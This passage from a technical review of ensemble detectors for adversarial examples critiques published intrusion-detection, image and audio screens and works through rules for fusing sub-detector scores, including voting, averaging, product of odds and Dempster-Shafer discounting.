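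Each sub-detector is a copy of one of the small networks with two layers added, so it uses only that network's features. Dividing the features among the small networks did not protect the IDS. The CW attack cut the IDS's F1 score from 81% to 15% on NSL-KDD, and the PGD attack cut it from 98% to 10% on CIC-IDS2017.

The researchers trained every sub-detector separately on each of the five datasets and tested each version on all five. The table gives the average accuracy over the 25 pairs of training and test datasets. The fused figures use the Dempster-Shafer rule, a formula for combining uncertain evidence, which gave the best average of the three fusion rules they tried.

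| IDS | Dataset | Sub-detectors | Best single one | All fused | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | NSL-KDD | 3 | 69.99% | 70.71% | 0.72 |
| Serial | CIC-IDS2017 | 3 | 76.28% | 78.30% | 2.02 |
| Parallel | NSL-KDD | 9 | 73.71% | 81.85% | 8.14 |
| Parallel | CIC-IDS2017 | 5 | 86.96% | 88.67% | 1.71 |

The three serial sub-detectors scored within about a point of one another on each dataset. Equally accurate detectors can make different mistakes, but if these had, fusion should have raised the score much more than it did. *TAD* concludes that they probably agreed on most records, since a further layer of the same network added little new information about the same input.

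The parallel sub-detectors varied much more, with averages from 50.2% to 87.0%. The researchers suggest that each attack changes only some features, so a sub-detector can catch it only if it receives features that changed. Different sub-detectors then catch different attacks, and fusion can combine their detections.

The NSL-KDD result fits this explanation. But on CIC-IDS2017, one sub-detector did nearly as well as all five together, and the gain from fusing them was slightly smaller than in the serial design. If we compare the fused screen with the best single sub-detector, the paper's conclusion that several detectors help more in the parallel IDS therefore depends heavily on NSL-KDD. Fusion also helps because the best sub-detector changes with the attack, and a defender may not know in advance which one to keep.

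Some of the variation also seems to come from failed training. One NSL-KDD sub-detector scored exactly 50.00% against FGSM after training on FGSM, but 97.33% after training on the mixed dataset. Its features must have contained signs of the attack, so FGSM leaving them unchanged can't explain the 50%. Fusion can compensate for a network that failed to train, but retraining it would be simpler.

The parallel test should also have included a single detector that used all the features. Without one, we can't tell how much of the parallel screen's performance comes from dividing the features among detectors. The serial sub-detectors can't serve as that comparison, because they were tested on records altered to fool a different IDS.

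The parallel figures also seem inconsistent. The mixed dataset contains the four attacks in equal parts, so accuracy on it should match the average of the four separate accuracies. The serial results do match, to within about half a point. But in the parallel results for CIC-IDS2017, a majority vote of sub-detectors trained on CW scored between 83.0% and 93.6% on the separate attacks and only 66.0% on the mixture. The researchers may have built the mixture differently for this test, but they don't say so. A difference of one or two points between parallel designs is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

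#### Attacks missing from the training data

Fusing the sub-detectors did not help when all of them missed the same attack. After training on FGSM alone, the fused parallel screen scored 51.0% against CW on NSL-KDD and 51.1% on CIC-IDS2017, barely better than guessing. One CIC-IDS2017 sub-detector had reached 60.4% by itself, so fusion made the result worse. After training on all four attacks, the fused screen scored 88.9% and 88.4% against CW on the two datasets, respectively.

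Its best-known results, 96.2% on NSL-KDD and 96.0% on CIC-IDS2017, come from training and testing on the mixed dataset. With equal numbers of clean and altered records,

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\,(d+1-f),$$

where $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. At 96.2% accuracy, the share of altered records missed and the share of clean records wrongly flagged add up to 7.6%. The paper doesn't report how they divide. The scores may also be slightly high, because the researchers checked their networks on the test data every ten rounds of training and kept the best version.

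### Dividing features by what an attacker controls

*Adv-Bot* gives each of its three small neural networks one of the feature groups introduced earlier.

| Sub-detector | Features it sees | Attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| Modifiable | Duration, packet count, incoming bytes, outgoing bytes | Direct |
| Dependent | Total bytes, bytes per packet, bytes per second, packets per second, ratio of outgoing to incoming bytes | Indirect, through the modifiable features |
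| Unmodifiable | Connection state and direction, types of port and address, type of service | None |

The data come from two public collections: CTU-13, which contains the Neris, Rbot and Virut botnets, and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which contains Zeus and Ares. The defender's half has more than 32,000 flows, equally divided between benign and malicious, and three quarters of them serve for training. Debicha builds the screen as follows:

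1. Alter malicious flows with the botnet attack described earlier.
2. Label the altered flows adversarial. Label all original flows clean, whether benign or malicious.
3. Train each network on its own group of features.
4. Weight each network by its overall detection rate, and combine the three outputs into probabilities that the flow is adversarial or clean.

The first two sub-detectors exceeded 96% in precision, recall and F1 on CTU-13 and reached about 99% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The one that used only unmodifiable features scored about 70%. The fused screen reached 97% on CTU-13 and 100% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, at most about one percentage point better than the better sub-detectors.

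The small gain is unsurprising, because the modifiable and dependent groups contain nearly the same information. The padded botnet flow from earlier has 865 bytes in 6 packets over 0.475 seconds. The dependent sub-detector receives the total of 865 bytes, about 144.2 bytes per packet and about 1,821 bytes per second. Dividing the total by those two rates gives the 6 packets and the 0.475 seconds. The sub-detector also receives the ratio of outgoing to incoming bytes, which together with the total gives the two byte counts. Except in cases such as a count of zero, each group can be calculated from the other. Two networks may still learn different things from the same information in different forms, but dividing the features this way does little to make that happen.

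Dividing the features this way also prevents the sub-detectors from using relationships between features in different groups. No sub-detector receives both the total byte count and the two counts that should add up to it, so none can detect a mismatch. Nor can any learn that a certain duration is unusual for a certain type of port. The test attack did not expose the first weakness, because it recalculated the dependent features correctly. A single network given all the features might have done as well as the three together, but Debicha gives no result for one.

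#### How much gets past both stages

In Debicha's tests, the unprotected intrusion detection system detected an average of 24.8% of altered flows, while the screen detected 93.4%. These averages cover 12 combinations: four sets of botnet traffic, each altered to fool a neural network, a random forest or a nearest-neighbour classifier. Rounded to the nearest whole percent, the screen flagged 100% of the Zeus and Ares flows altered to fool the neural network, but only 84% of those altered to fool the random forest. The test attacks used the same algorithm as the attacks the screen was built to stop, so the average doesn't show how well it would catch traffic altered in another way.

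The 96.9% reported for the IDS behind the screen is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on which flows it counts. If it describes the whole pipeline, 3.1% of altered flows get past both stages. If it covers only altered flows that have already passed the screen, the share is

$$(1-0.934)\times(1-0.969)\approx 0.002,$$

or about 0.2%. The two interpretations differ by a factor of 15.

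The individual results conflict with the whole-pipeline interpretation. For Neris flows based on the neural network, the screen alone flagged 95%, but the figure for the protected IDS is 93%. Two stages can't stop fewer altered flows than the first stops alone. The protected IDS also has the lower figure in three of the other 11 combinations.

Debicha describes the figure as showing the effect of altered flows that reached the IDS, which supports the other interpretation. But then an IDS that caught only 1% of the neural-network-based Rbot flows would have caught 97% of the few that the screen missed. The screen let through almost none of the neural-network-based Zeus and Ares flows, yet the reported IDS rate for them is 100%.

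A third possibility is that the 96.9% also includes ordinary, unaltered attacks, which the IDS detects at similar rates (nearly all of them on CTU-13 and 100% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018). This would explain the pattern, though the thesis doesn't confirm it. The figure would then be very weak evidence about altered flows. In any case, the screen stopped all but 6.6% of altered flows, so at most 6.6% got past both stages.

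### A detector that sees no alteration

The unmodifiable sub-detector's score of about 70% is strange, because the attack doesn't change its input. An altered flow and its malicious original have the same port types, direction and type of service, so the network must give both the same output and can't distinguish them.

Debicha says this sub-detector behaves randomly, but random guessing would score about 50% on equal numbers of altered and clean flows, so something else probably raised the result. All the altered flows started as malicious ones, while the clean class includes benign flows, so the network can do better than chance by learning which ports, directions and connection states are typical of botnets. It would then be detecting malicious traffic, which is the job of the IDS behind it.

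The size of the score fits this explanation. The thesis doesn't give the exact proportions in this test, but suppose, for illustration, that half the flows are altered, a quarter are unaltered attacks and a quarter are benign. A network that flags everything malicious and passes everything benign is wrong only on the unaltered attacks, so its accuracy is 75% even though it can't detect alteration. A network slightly worse at recognizing malicious traffic would score about 70%. With these proportions, the other two sub-detectors could not have exceeded 96% by recognizing malicious traffic alone, so they must have detected alteration as well.

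If the explanation is right, the unmodifiable sub-detector raises the suspicion score of unaltered attacks and of benign flows that look like botnet traffic. Rejecting a benign flow is a false alarm. Rejecting an unaltered attack does little harm if the system blocks it, but it misleads staff who want to know whether someone is trying to evade the IDS.

A designer could check for this by testing the sub-detector only on malicious flows, half of them altered. If it has learned to detect malicious flows instead of altered ones, its accuracy should fall to 50%. Choosing different training data can prevent the problem. *TAD* altered both benign and malicious records, so whether a record was malicious did not indicate its label. However, attackers have little reason to disguise benign traffic, so a real screen would seldom encounter records like the altered benign ones.

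### Finding detectors that fail on different inputs

Models trained with different learning algorithms can still make the same mistakes. In another experiment, Debicha built an IDS that took a majority vote of a support vector machine, a decision tree, logistic regression, a random forest and linear discriminant analysis, all trained on the same records with the same features. FGSM and PGD records made to fool a separate neural network still reduced the vote's accuracy, although the decision tree and the random forest resisted better than the others when tested alone. The experiment tested an ensemble of classifiers rather than a screen, but a screen whose detectors all use the same features could fail in the same way.

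#### Three measures of the same image

Different calculations on the same data can still be useful. In *Unity is strength*, Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2023) built an image screen called ENAD from three detectors that all read the protected classifier's activations. One uses the Mahalanobis distance and another uses local intrinsic dimensionality. The third is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples and flags anything outside it as suspicious. Each detector produces a score for every layer it reads, and logistic regression combines all the scores, as in MANDA.

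Craighero and colleagues put both the original images and copies with random noise that the classifier still gets right in the clean class. A detector that responded to any disturbance would flag the noisy copies too, so detectors have to learn something more specific to the attacks.

The evaluation of ENAD covered two image classifiers, three datasets and four attacks, which makes 24 combinations. When the attack was the same in training and testing, ENAD had the best results in 21 combinations and came within 1% of the best in the other three. Its gains were largest against DeepFool and CW, the hardest attacks to detect.

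Craighero and colleagues describe the three detectors' predictions as "scarcely overlapping", which overstates the difference. In their comparison of the Mahalanobis detector with the one-class detector, the largest group of altered images was the one both detectors caught. A substantial number were caught by only one, which makes combining the two worthwhile. The detectors also differed in which layers were most useful. The middle layers separated clean and altered images best for FGSM, while the last layer did so for a repeated version of FGSM.

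That specialisation becomes a weakness when the attack changes, because the weights on the layers and detectors suit the attack used in training. Craighero and colleagues trained ENAD on ordinary CW examples and tested it on a version of CW designed to produce more confident mistakes. ENAD was the best detector for one combination of classifier and dataset. It came second for all the others, where the defender would have done better with one well-chosen detector than with the ensemble.

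#### Six ways to change a recording

*Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) combines six detectors for speech that work much like feature squeezing. Each one changes a recording slightly, runs the speech classifier again and flags the recording if the recognised word changes. Four compress the audio, each in a different format (MP3, AAC, Opus or Speex). The fifth removes frequencies outside the normal range of speech, and the sixth shifts the sound towards one side and makes the recording 1% longer.

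The researchers used 1,800 ordinary recordings and 1,800 adversarial ones made by an attack that needs no access to the classifier's gradients. The results below are for two of the single detectors and the two voting rules.

| Screen | Precision | Detection rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency filter alone | 97.3% | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Speex alone | 93.7% | 88.5% | 0.910 |
| At least three votes out of six | 96.1% | 88.1% | 0.919 |
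| At least two votes out of six | 93.5% | 91.2% | 0.924 |

Adding five detectors raised the best F1 score from 0.910 to 0.924. This small difference is uncertain because the researchers tested the single detectors on all the recordings but the voting rules on a held-out half.

The six detectors' mistakes overlapped, so the ensemble lost most of the benefit that independent detectors would have provided. Individually, the detectors caught 70.7%, 81.2%, 40.6%, 82.4%, 81.8% and 88.5% of adversarial recordings. If their mistakes were independent, a rule requiring at least two detectors to flag a recording would miss only about 0.3% of adversarial recordings. The rule actually missed 8.8%, nearly 30 times as many.

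Rajaratnam and colleagues found a likely reason why the screen missed some recordings. The attack had changed the average frequency of those recordings by 988 Hz, compared with 1,176 Hz for the ones the screen caught. They infer that the missed alterations lay at lower frequencies, where human speech is. Compression for voice calls is designed to preserve speech, and the frequency filter lets it pass, so an alteration in that range can survive several of the six changes. Adding another method that preserves speech equally well would probably leave many of the same recordings undetected.

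More than half of the two-vote screen's false alarms stopped recordings that the speech classifier would have got wrong anyway. The classifier correctly recognised only 40.4% of the ordinary recordings that the screen wrongly flagged, compared with 92.7% of those that the screen passed.

#### Deciding whether to add a detector

A new detector's value in an ensemble depends less on its overall accuracy than on how many altered inputs it catches that the existing screen misses. Suppose a screen misses 100 of 1,000 altered inputs. A new detector that catches only the other 900 adds nothing, but one that catches just 400 could be valuable if they include 60 of the 100 that the screen missed.

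The designer has to compare the old and new screens at the same false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags more inputs of every kind will also catch some of the adversarial inputs the old screen missed. The test should include attacks absent from training, because the FGSM-trained sub-detectors in *TAD* looked complementary until they were tested on CW. It should also include a single detector that receives all the available features, to show whether several detectors were necessary.

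## Combining the detectors' scores into one decision

One fusion rule can reject an input that another accepts, even when both use the same sub-detector scores. Suppose three sub-detectors give a flow scores of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.30. Each score $p_i$ estimates the probability that the flow is adversarial. In earlier tests, the sub-detectors had reliabilities $w_i$ of 0.96, 0.96 and 0.70. The scores are invented, but the reliabilities are close to the results of the three sub-detectors in *Adv-Bot*. For comparison, every rule below rejects the flow if the rule's result exceeds 0.5, although a real screen would set its threshold from data.

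### Counting alarms

The any-alarm rule rejects an input if $\max_i p_i>0.5$. It rejects this flow because one score is 0.95. The rule suits sub-detectors that each recognise a different attack, since one detection is enough, but it also lets any sub-detector cause a false alarm. If $n$ sub-detectors each have a false-alarm rate $f$ and their errors are independent, the screen's false-alarm rate is $1-(1-f)^n$. At 5% each, three sub-detectors give a rate of 14.3% and nine give 37.0%. The rate is lower if the sub-detectors tend to raise false alarms on the same inputs, but never lower than that of the worst sub-detector.

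A majority vote rejects an input if more than half of the scores exceed 0.5. It passes this flow because only one of the three sub-detectors raises an alarm. The vote works well if most sub-detectors can detect the attack and their errors are independent. Three independent sub-detectors that each detect 90% of altered inputs with 5% false alarms would together detect 97.2% with 0.7% false alarms. But if each detects only 40%, the vote detects 35%. The vote also ignores confidence, so a score of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99.

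### Averaging the scores

A weighted average keeps the confidence:

$$\bar p=\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For the example flow this gives $1.41/2.62=0.54$, or 0.52 with equal weights. The "simple Bayes average" in *TAD* is the version with equal weights.

*Adv-Bot* uses the weighted version under another name. Debicha calls its rule "Bayesian fusion" and writes the probability that a flow is adversarial as

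$$P_a=\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i p_i+\sum_i w_i(1-p_i)}.$$

The two sums in the denominator add up to $\sum_i w_i$, so this is exactly the weighted average above. Neither rule applies Bayes' theorem.

The weights are too similar to matter much, although Debicha credits them with preventing the weak third sub-detector from harming the screen. That sub-detector still has 27% of the vote, compared with 33% under equal weights. Even one that performed no better than chance, with an accuracy of 0.50 on balanced data, would get 21% alongside two with accuracies of 0.96. If the two good sub-detectors both score an altered flow 0.95 and the weak one scores it 0, the weighted average is 0.70 and the unweighted average is 0.63, so the screen rejects the flow either way.

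An average also can't exceed the highest individual score. If three sub-detectors all score an input 0.80, the average is 0.80, which is right if they all rely on the same evidence but too low if each has found separate evidence of alteration.

### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' theorem provides a way to add up separate evidence. Let $O_0$ be the odds that an input is adversarial before anyone looks at the scores. If each sub-detector's score is an accurate probability, and half of its training data were altered, then the combined odds are

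$$O=O_0\prod_i\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},\qquad P_a=\frac{O}{1+O}.$$

The formula assumes that the sub-detectors' errors are independent among altered inputs and among clean ones. For the example flow, the separate odds are 19, 0.43 and 0.43. Their product is 3.49, which gives a probability of 0.78 if the starting odds are even. Three scores of 0.80 now give a probability of 0.98.

The combined probability depends heavily on the starting odds. The 0.78 applies to a test set in which half the flows are adversarial, not to ordinary traffic. If only one flow in 1,000 is adversarial, the same three scores give a probability of about 0.0035.

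The product rule also handles extreme scores poorly. A single score of zero makes the whole product zero, and one badly overconfident sub-detector can outweigh two good ones with a score near zero. If two sub-detectors score an input 0.95 and a third scores it 0.0001, the product rule gives 0.03.

### Dempster-Shafer combination

A score of 0.50 could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by allowing part of a source's belief to remain uncommitted. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning*, use it to combine different kinds of medical scan, and their definitions apply directly to screening for adversarial examples.

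Each sub-detector divides a total belief of 1 into three parts, called masses: $m(a)$ for "adversarial", $m(c)$ for "clean", and $m(\Omega)$ for "either". The last part measures ignorance. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses from two sources and adds up the products that support the same conclusion:

$$m(a)=\frac{m_1(a)m_2(a)+m_1(a)m_2(\Omega)+m_1(\Omega)m_2(a)}{1-\kappa},$$

$$\kappa=m_1(a)m_2(c)+m_1(c)m_2(a).$$

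The formula for $m(c)$ has the same form, and $m(\Omega)=m_1(\Omega)m_2(\Omega)/(1-\kappa)$. The conflict $\kappa$ is the share of belief that falls on contradictory conclusions. Dempster's rule discards this share and scales up the rest. The screen combines three or more sub-detectors by applying the rule repeatedly, in any order. Like the product of odds, the rule requires independent evidence.

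To reach a decision, the screen can split the remaining ignorance equally between the two classes. This gives the pignistic probability, $m(a)+m(\Omega)/2$.

If a designer sets $m(a)=p_i$ and $m(c)=1-p_i$, with nothing left for ignorance, Dempster's rule becomes the product of odds with even starting odds, and the example flow again gets 0.78. *TAD* may have used this form. Each of its sub-detectors outputs a single number between 0 and 1. According to the paper, the rule eliminates a conclusion only when a detector is 100% confident in the other one, which is also true of the product of odds.

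The pignistic probability alone can hide conflict between sub-detectors. Scores of 0.99 and 0.01 combine to 0.50 with a conflict of 0.98, but two sub-detectors that provide no evidence either way also give 0.50, with no conflict. If the conflict $\kappa$ reaches 1, the combination rule is undefined because it would divide by zero. *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) recommends discounting the sources when conflict is high.

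### Discounting by overall reliability

Discounting moves some of a source's belief into ignorance. With a reliability of $\beta$ between 0 and 1, classical discounting gives

$$m'(a)=\beta m(a),\qquad m'(c)=\beta m(c),\qquad m'(\Omega)=1-\beta+\beta m(\Omega).$$

*Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework* (Mercier, Quost and Denœux, 2006) explains this formula by assuming that a source is either reliable, in which case we adopt its belief, or unreliable, in which case we ignore its belief and know nothing. The formula follows if our belief that the source is reliable equals $\beta$.

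Applied to the example flow, it produces these masses:

| Sub-detector | Adversarial | Clean | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (score 0.95, reliability 0.96) | 0.912 | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| 2 (score 0.30, reliability 0.96) | 0.288 | 0.672 | 0.040 |
| 3 (score 0.30, reliability 0.70) | 0.210 | 0.490 | 0.300 |

The conflict between sub-detectors 1 and 2 is $0.912\times0.672+0.048\times0.288=0.627$. Dividing the other products by $1-0.627=0.373$ gives masses of 0.832 for adversarial, 0.164 for clean and 0.004 for either. Adding sub-detector 3 changes these masses to 0.762, 0.235 and 0.002, so the pignistic probability that the input is adversarial is 0.76.

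| Fusion rule | Result for the example flow | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 1 alarm | Reject |
| Majority vote | 1 alarm out of 3 | Pass |
| Equal-weight average | 0.52 | Reject |
| Weighted average | 0.54 | Reject |
| Product of odds, even starting odds | 0.78 | Reject |
| Dempster-Shafer, no discounting | 0.78 | Reject |
| Dempster-Shafer, classical discounting | 0.76 | Reject |

Discounting makes little difference here, but a large one when a score is extreme. For the scores 0.95, 0.95 and 0.0001, the undiscounted result was 0.03. With a reliability of 0.96 for all three sub-detectors, it rises to 0.82. This happens because discounting sets a lower limit on each class's plausibility (its own mass plus $m(\Omega)$), which is 0.04 for a source with reliability 0.96. Dempster's rule multiplies plausibilities, apart from a common scaling factor, so one such sub-detector can shift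 the ratio between the classes by a factor of at most 25. With a reliability of 0.70, the maximum factor is about 3.3.

### A separate reliability for each class

One reliability figure can't distinguish a sub-detector that flags everything from one that flags nothing, because both score 50% on balanced data. Contextual discounting uses a separate figure for each class. Mercier and his co-authors define $\beta_a$ as the belief that a source is reliable when the input is really adversarial, and $\beta_c$ as the same belief when the input is really clean. For two classes and a source with no mass on contradictions, the result is

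$$m'(a)=\beta_c\,m(a),\qquad m'(c)=\beta_a\,m(c),$$

with the rest going to $\Omega$. If $\beta_a=\beta_c$, this is the same as classical discounting.

An alarm is informative only if the sub-detector seldom raises one for clean inputs, so the alarm's weight has to depend on $\beta_c$, which is why the coefficients look reversed. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a cardiologist who assigns 0.7 to heart disease, 0.2 to lung disease and 0.1 to either. The cardiologist is fully reliable for patients with heart disease but only 60% reliable for those with lung disease. Discounting reduces the belief in heart disease to $0.6\times0.7=0.42$, because a lung patient might well have received the same diagnosis, and leaves the belief in lung disease at 0.2.

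The same calculation can change the decision on the example flow. Suppose sub-detector 1, which scored the flow 0.95, has a reliability of 0.96 on adversarial inputs but only 0.60 on clean ones. Its alarm then carries much less weight, and the combined probability falls from 0.76 to 0.40, so the flow passes. If the two reliabilities are swapped, the combined probability is 0.77, because a sub-detector that often misses attacks can still raise trustworthy alarms if it rarely flags clean inputs.

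#### Using F-scores as reliabilities

Debicha proposes a different kind of contextual discounting. The designer classifies training data using one source at a time and calculates an F-score for each class, which combines the precision and recall for that class. The F-score then weakens the belief in the same class:

$$m'(a)=F_a\,m(a),\qquad m'(c)=F_c\,m(c),$$

again with the rest going to $\Omega$. Kurdej and Cherfaoui (2013), in *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory*, also weaken the belief in the class to which the coefficient belongs. They consider Mercier's version counter-intuitive, especially with many classes, but accept that it is well justified for its own definition of reliability.

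The disagreement is about what the coefficient means. Kurdej and Cherfaoui's coefficient corrects a source that assigns too much belief to a class, whereas Mercier's describes how the source behaves when a class is the true one. With two classes, the formulas give the same result if the coefficients are swapped. An F-score fits neither meaning exactly because it combines precision, which is calculated over the inputs the source assigns to a class, with recall, which is calculated over the inputs that truly belong to it.

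An alarm from a sub-detector that flags every input contains no information, but some discounting methods still leave mass on "adversarial". On balanced data, this sub-detector has an accuracy of 0.50 and an F-score of 0.67 for the adversarial class. Classical discounting with accuracy as the reliability leaves a mass of 0.50, and the F-score version leaves 0.67. Mercier's formula leaves none if the designer sets the reliability for each class to the share of that class the sub-detector gets right, which is 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for clean ones.

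*Adv-Bot* describes its method as contextual discounting, but it multiplies both of a sub-detector's class probabilities by the same weight, as in classical discounting. Unlike classical discounting, it doesn't transfer the removed belief to ignorance, because dividing by the total weight makes the probabilities sum to 1 again.

### Results on network traffic

*TAD* compared majority voting, the equal-weight average and Dempster-Shafer combination in both of its IDS designs. The table gives the average accuracy over the same 25 pairs of training and test datasets as before.

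| IDS and dataset | Majority vote | Average | Dempster-Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, NSL-KDD | 69.92% | 70.65% | 70.71% |
| Serial, CIC-IDS2017 | 76.67% | 78.14% | 78.30% |
| Parallel, NSL-KDD | 65.14% | 80.56% | 81.85% |
| Parallel, CIC-IDS2017 | 80.07% | 86.41% | 88.67% |

Majority voting was clearly worst in the parallel design, where only a few sub-detectors may detect an attack. On both datasets it did worse than the best single sub-detector. Using the scores instead of the votes solved most of this problem.

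The evidence for choosing Dempster-Shafer over a plain average is much weaker. Its advantage is negligible in the serial design and only 1.3 to 2.3 points in the parallel one, where the results are too inconsistent for such small differences to be reliable. For example, after training on all four attacks, Dempster-Shafer beat the average on CIC-IDS2017 by 10.5 points against CW and 8.2 against DeepFool, but by only 0.9 on the mixed dataset.

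The poor votes can't be due only to sub-detectors that classify nearly everything as legitimate, which is the explanation *TAD* gives. On NSL-KDD, six of the nine sub-detectors trained on FGSM scored exactly 50.00% against FGSM. If all six had passed everything, at most three sub-detectors could have raised an alarm, fewer than the five needed for a majority. The majority vote would then also have scored 50%, but it scored 90.48%. If the same trained sub-detectors took part in both tests, at least two of the six must have flagged most records, including clean ones. Measuring each sub-detector's reliability separately for each class would help here, but none of the three rules in *TAD* uses reliabilities.

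#### An IDS built on evidence theory

Debicha tested F-score discounting in an IDS called Boosted PR-DS, which classifies ordinary traffic and isn't a screen. It treats each of the 41 features in NSL-KDD as a separate source and works as follows:

1. For each feature, estimate how common every value is in each class, using a smoothed histogram.
2. When a new record arrives, compare the class densities for its value of that feature. If they are 0.02 for benign traffic and 0.05 for attacks, the overlap of 0.02 becomes ignorance and the difference of 0.03 becomes evidence of an attack. Scaled to add up to 1, the masses are 0.4 and 0.6.
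3. Weaken the masses using the feature's F-scores. An F-score of 0.8 for attacks would reduce the 0.6 to 0.48 and raise ignorance to 0.52.
4. Combine the masses from all the features, and choose the class with the highest pignistic probability.

Cross-validation on the training data selects the smoothing method and the fusion rule. The table compares the accuracy of Boosted PR-DS with that of some other methods in the thesis. The dataset's creators made KDDTest-21, a harder subset of KDDTest+, by removing records that classifiers usually got right.

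| Method | KDDTest+ | KDDTest-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted PR-DS | 80.62% | 81.84% |
| Earlier PR-DS | 73.28% | 49.48% |
| Recurrent neural network | 83.28% | 68.55% |
| Random forest | 80.67% | 63.26% |
| Support vector machine | 69.52% | 42.29% |

Debicha presents the result on KDDTest-21 as evidence that Boosted PR-DS outperforms the other methods, and attributes it mainly to the discounting and the choice of smoothing method and fusion rule. But 9,698 of the 11,850 records in KDDTest-21 (81.84%) are attacks, so a program that labelled every record an attack would get exactly the same accuracy as Boosted PR-DS. The match may be a coincidence, but the accuracy figure can't rule out that Boosted PR-DS labelled every record an attack. Oddly, Boosted PR-DS also did better on this hard subset than on the full set, while every other method lost at least 14 points.

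Calling everything an attack would score only 57% on KDDTest+, so the result there can't have the same explanation. But Boosted PR-DS only matches a random forest on that set. It scores 7.3 points higher than the earlier PR-DS, but the two versions differ in several ways, so the thesis doesn't show how much of the gain comes from discounting.

### When sub-detectors share information

Both the product of odds and Dempster's rule count shared evidence more than once, and the effect grows quickly with the number of detectors that share it. For example, if nine identical sub-detectors each give a score of 0.60, the product of odds gives a combined probability of 0.97, although the nine together provide no more evidence than one.

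*Adv-Bot* would have this problem if it used either rule, because its modifiable and dependent sub-detectors receive nearly the same information in different forms. Suppose both give a clean flow a score of 0.70 and the unmodifiable sub-detector gives it 0.20. The product rule gives 0.58 and rejects the flow. Counting the shared evidence only once would give 0.37, and the flow would pass.

Discounting by accuracy doesn't correct this, because two copies of a good sub-detector are both accurate and so both get a high reliability. With the *Adv-Bot* reliabilities, discounted Dempster-Shafer combination gives the same flow a score of 0.71 if both copies are counted and 0.53 if only one is. A weighted average also counts the shared evidence twice, which raises the result from 0.49 to 0.57, but it can never exceed the 0.70 of the individual scores. That limit is a good reason for *Adv-Bot* to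 use an average, regardless of what the thesis calls the rule.

In the opening example, if sub-detectors 1 and 2 receive nearly the same information, their scores of 0.95 and 0.30 suggest that one of them is wrong. The product rule's 0.78 then has no sound basis, because the rule treats the two scores as independent evidence.

A designer with enough labelled examples can learn how far the sub-detectors overlap. One way is to fit a logistic regression to their log-odds:

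$$\log\frac{P_a}{1-P_a}=b+\sum_i v_i\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Multiplying the odds is the special case where every weight $v_i$ equals 1. If two sub-detectors are identical, their fitted weights can add up to the weight that one of them would get alone. MANDA and ENAD also combine their scores by logistic regression, but without first converting them to log-odds. The drawback of fitting the weights is that they depend on the adversarial examples used.

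### Reliabilities under an unfamiliar attack

Discounting also depends on known attacks. Among the *TAD* sub-detectors trained on FGSM for the parallel NSL-KDD design, number 9 scored 99.79% against FGSM but 64.47% against DeepFool, while number 3 scored 50.00% against FGSM and 87.04% against DeepFool. Some of this difference may come from unstable training, but a designer who measured reliability on FGSM would trust the wrong sub-detector against DeepFool.

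Suppose detector 9 gives a record made with DeepFool a score of 0.10 and detector 3 gives it 0.90. If the detectors' reliabilities are based on their FGSM results, discounted Dempster-Shafer combination gives 0.16 and passes the record. Reliabilities based on their DeepFool results would give 0.67. Ignoring reliability gives 0.50, so using the FGSM reliabilities here is worse than using none.

Using one reliability for adversarial inputs and another for clean ones doesn't solve this, because different attacks affect the sub-detectors differently. A designer could treat each known attack as its own class, but the sub-detectors' reliability on a new attack would still be unmeasured.

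An attack may also make a sub-detector consistently wrong. *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms* (Pichon, Mercier and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between a source's relevance and its truthfulness. The discounting methods above deal only with relevance. They ignore a source whose reliability is set to zero, but they can't reverse its scores if it starts rating altered inputs as safer than clean ones, as the unadapted image detector in *GraphRectify* did.

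Ignorance can instead depend on the individual input. Huang and colleagues describe a network that compares each input with a set of learned typical examples, called prototypes. A prototype's similarity to the input is

$$s_i=\alpha_i\exp(-\gamma_i\|x-\pi_i\|^2),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the prototype and $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are learned. The prototype divides a mass of $s_i$ among the classes and leaves $1-s_i$ as ignorance. An input unlike any prototype therefore produces mostly ignorance, however reliable the network was in training. Huang and colleagues applied this to tumour scans, where nobody was trying to mislead the network. In a screen it could reduce confident mistakes about unfamiliar attacks, but only if the altered inputs lie far from the prototypes, and an altered flow that closely imitates ordinary traffic would not.

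## Using adversarial training alongside the screen

Any screen will miss some altered inputs, which the protected classifier must then handle on its own. Adversarial training can prepare the classifier for these inputs, for example by training it to label a botnet flow as malicious even when the flow has been padded and delayed. A defender can also use adversarial training to strengthen the screen, or to build a second classifier that does the screening.

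### A single training step

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep a model's error $J$ small on the training data. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the error small even after the worst permitted change to each example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* made this form standard:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

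The inner maximization is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the adversarial examples that attack produces. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD usually approximates it.

A very small intrusion detection system (IDS) can illustrate one step of adversarial training. Suppose it computes $z=2x_1-x_2-0.5$ from two scaled features and calls a flow malicious if $z$ is above zero. A malicious flow with features $(1.0,\,0.5)$ scores 1.0, so the IDS classifies it correctly. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.4.

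1. The attack lowers the first feature and raises the second, because that reduces $z$ fastest. The altered flow is $(0.6,\,0.9)$ and scores $-0.2$, so the IDS calls it benign.
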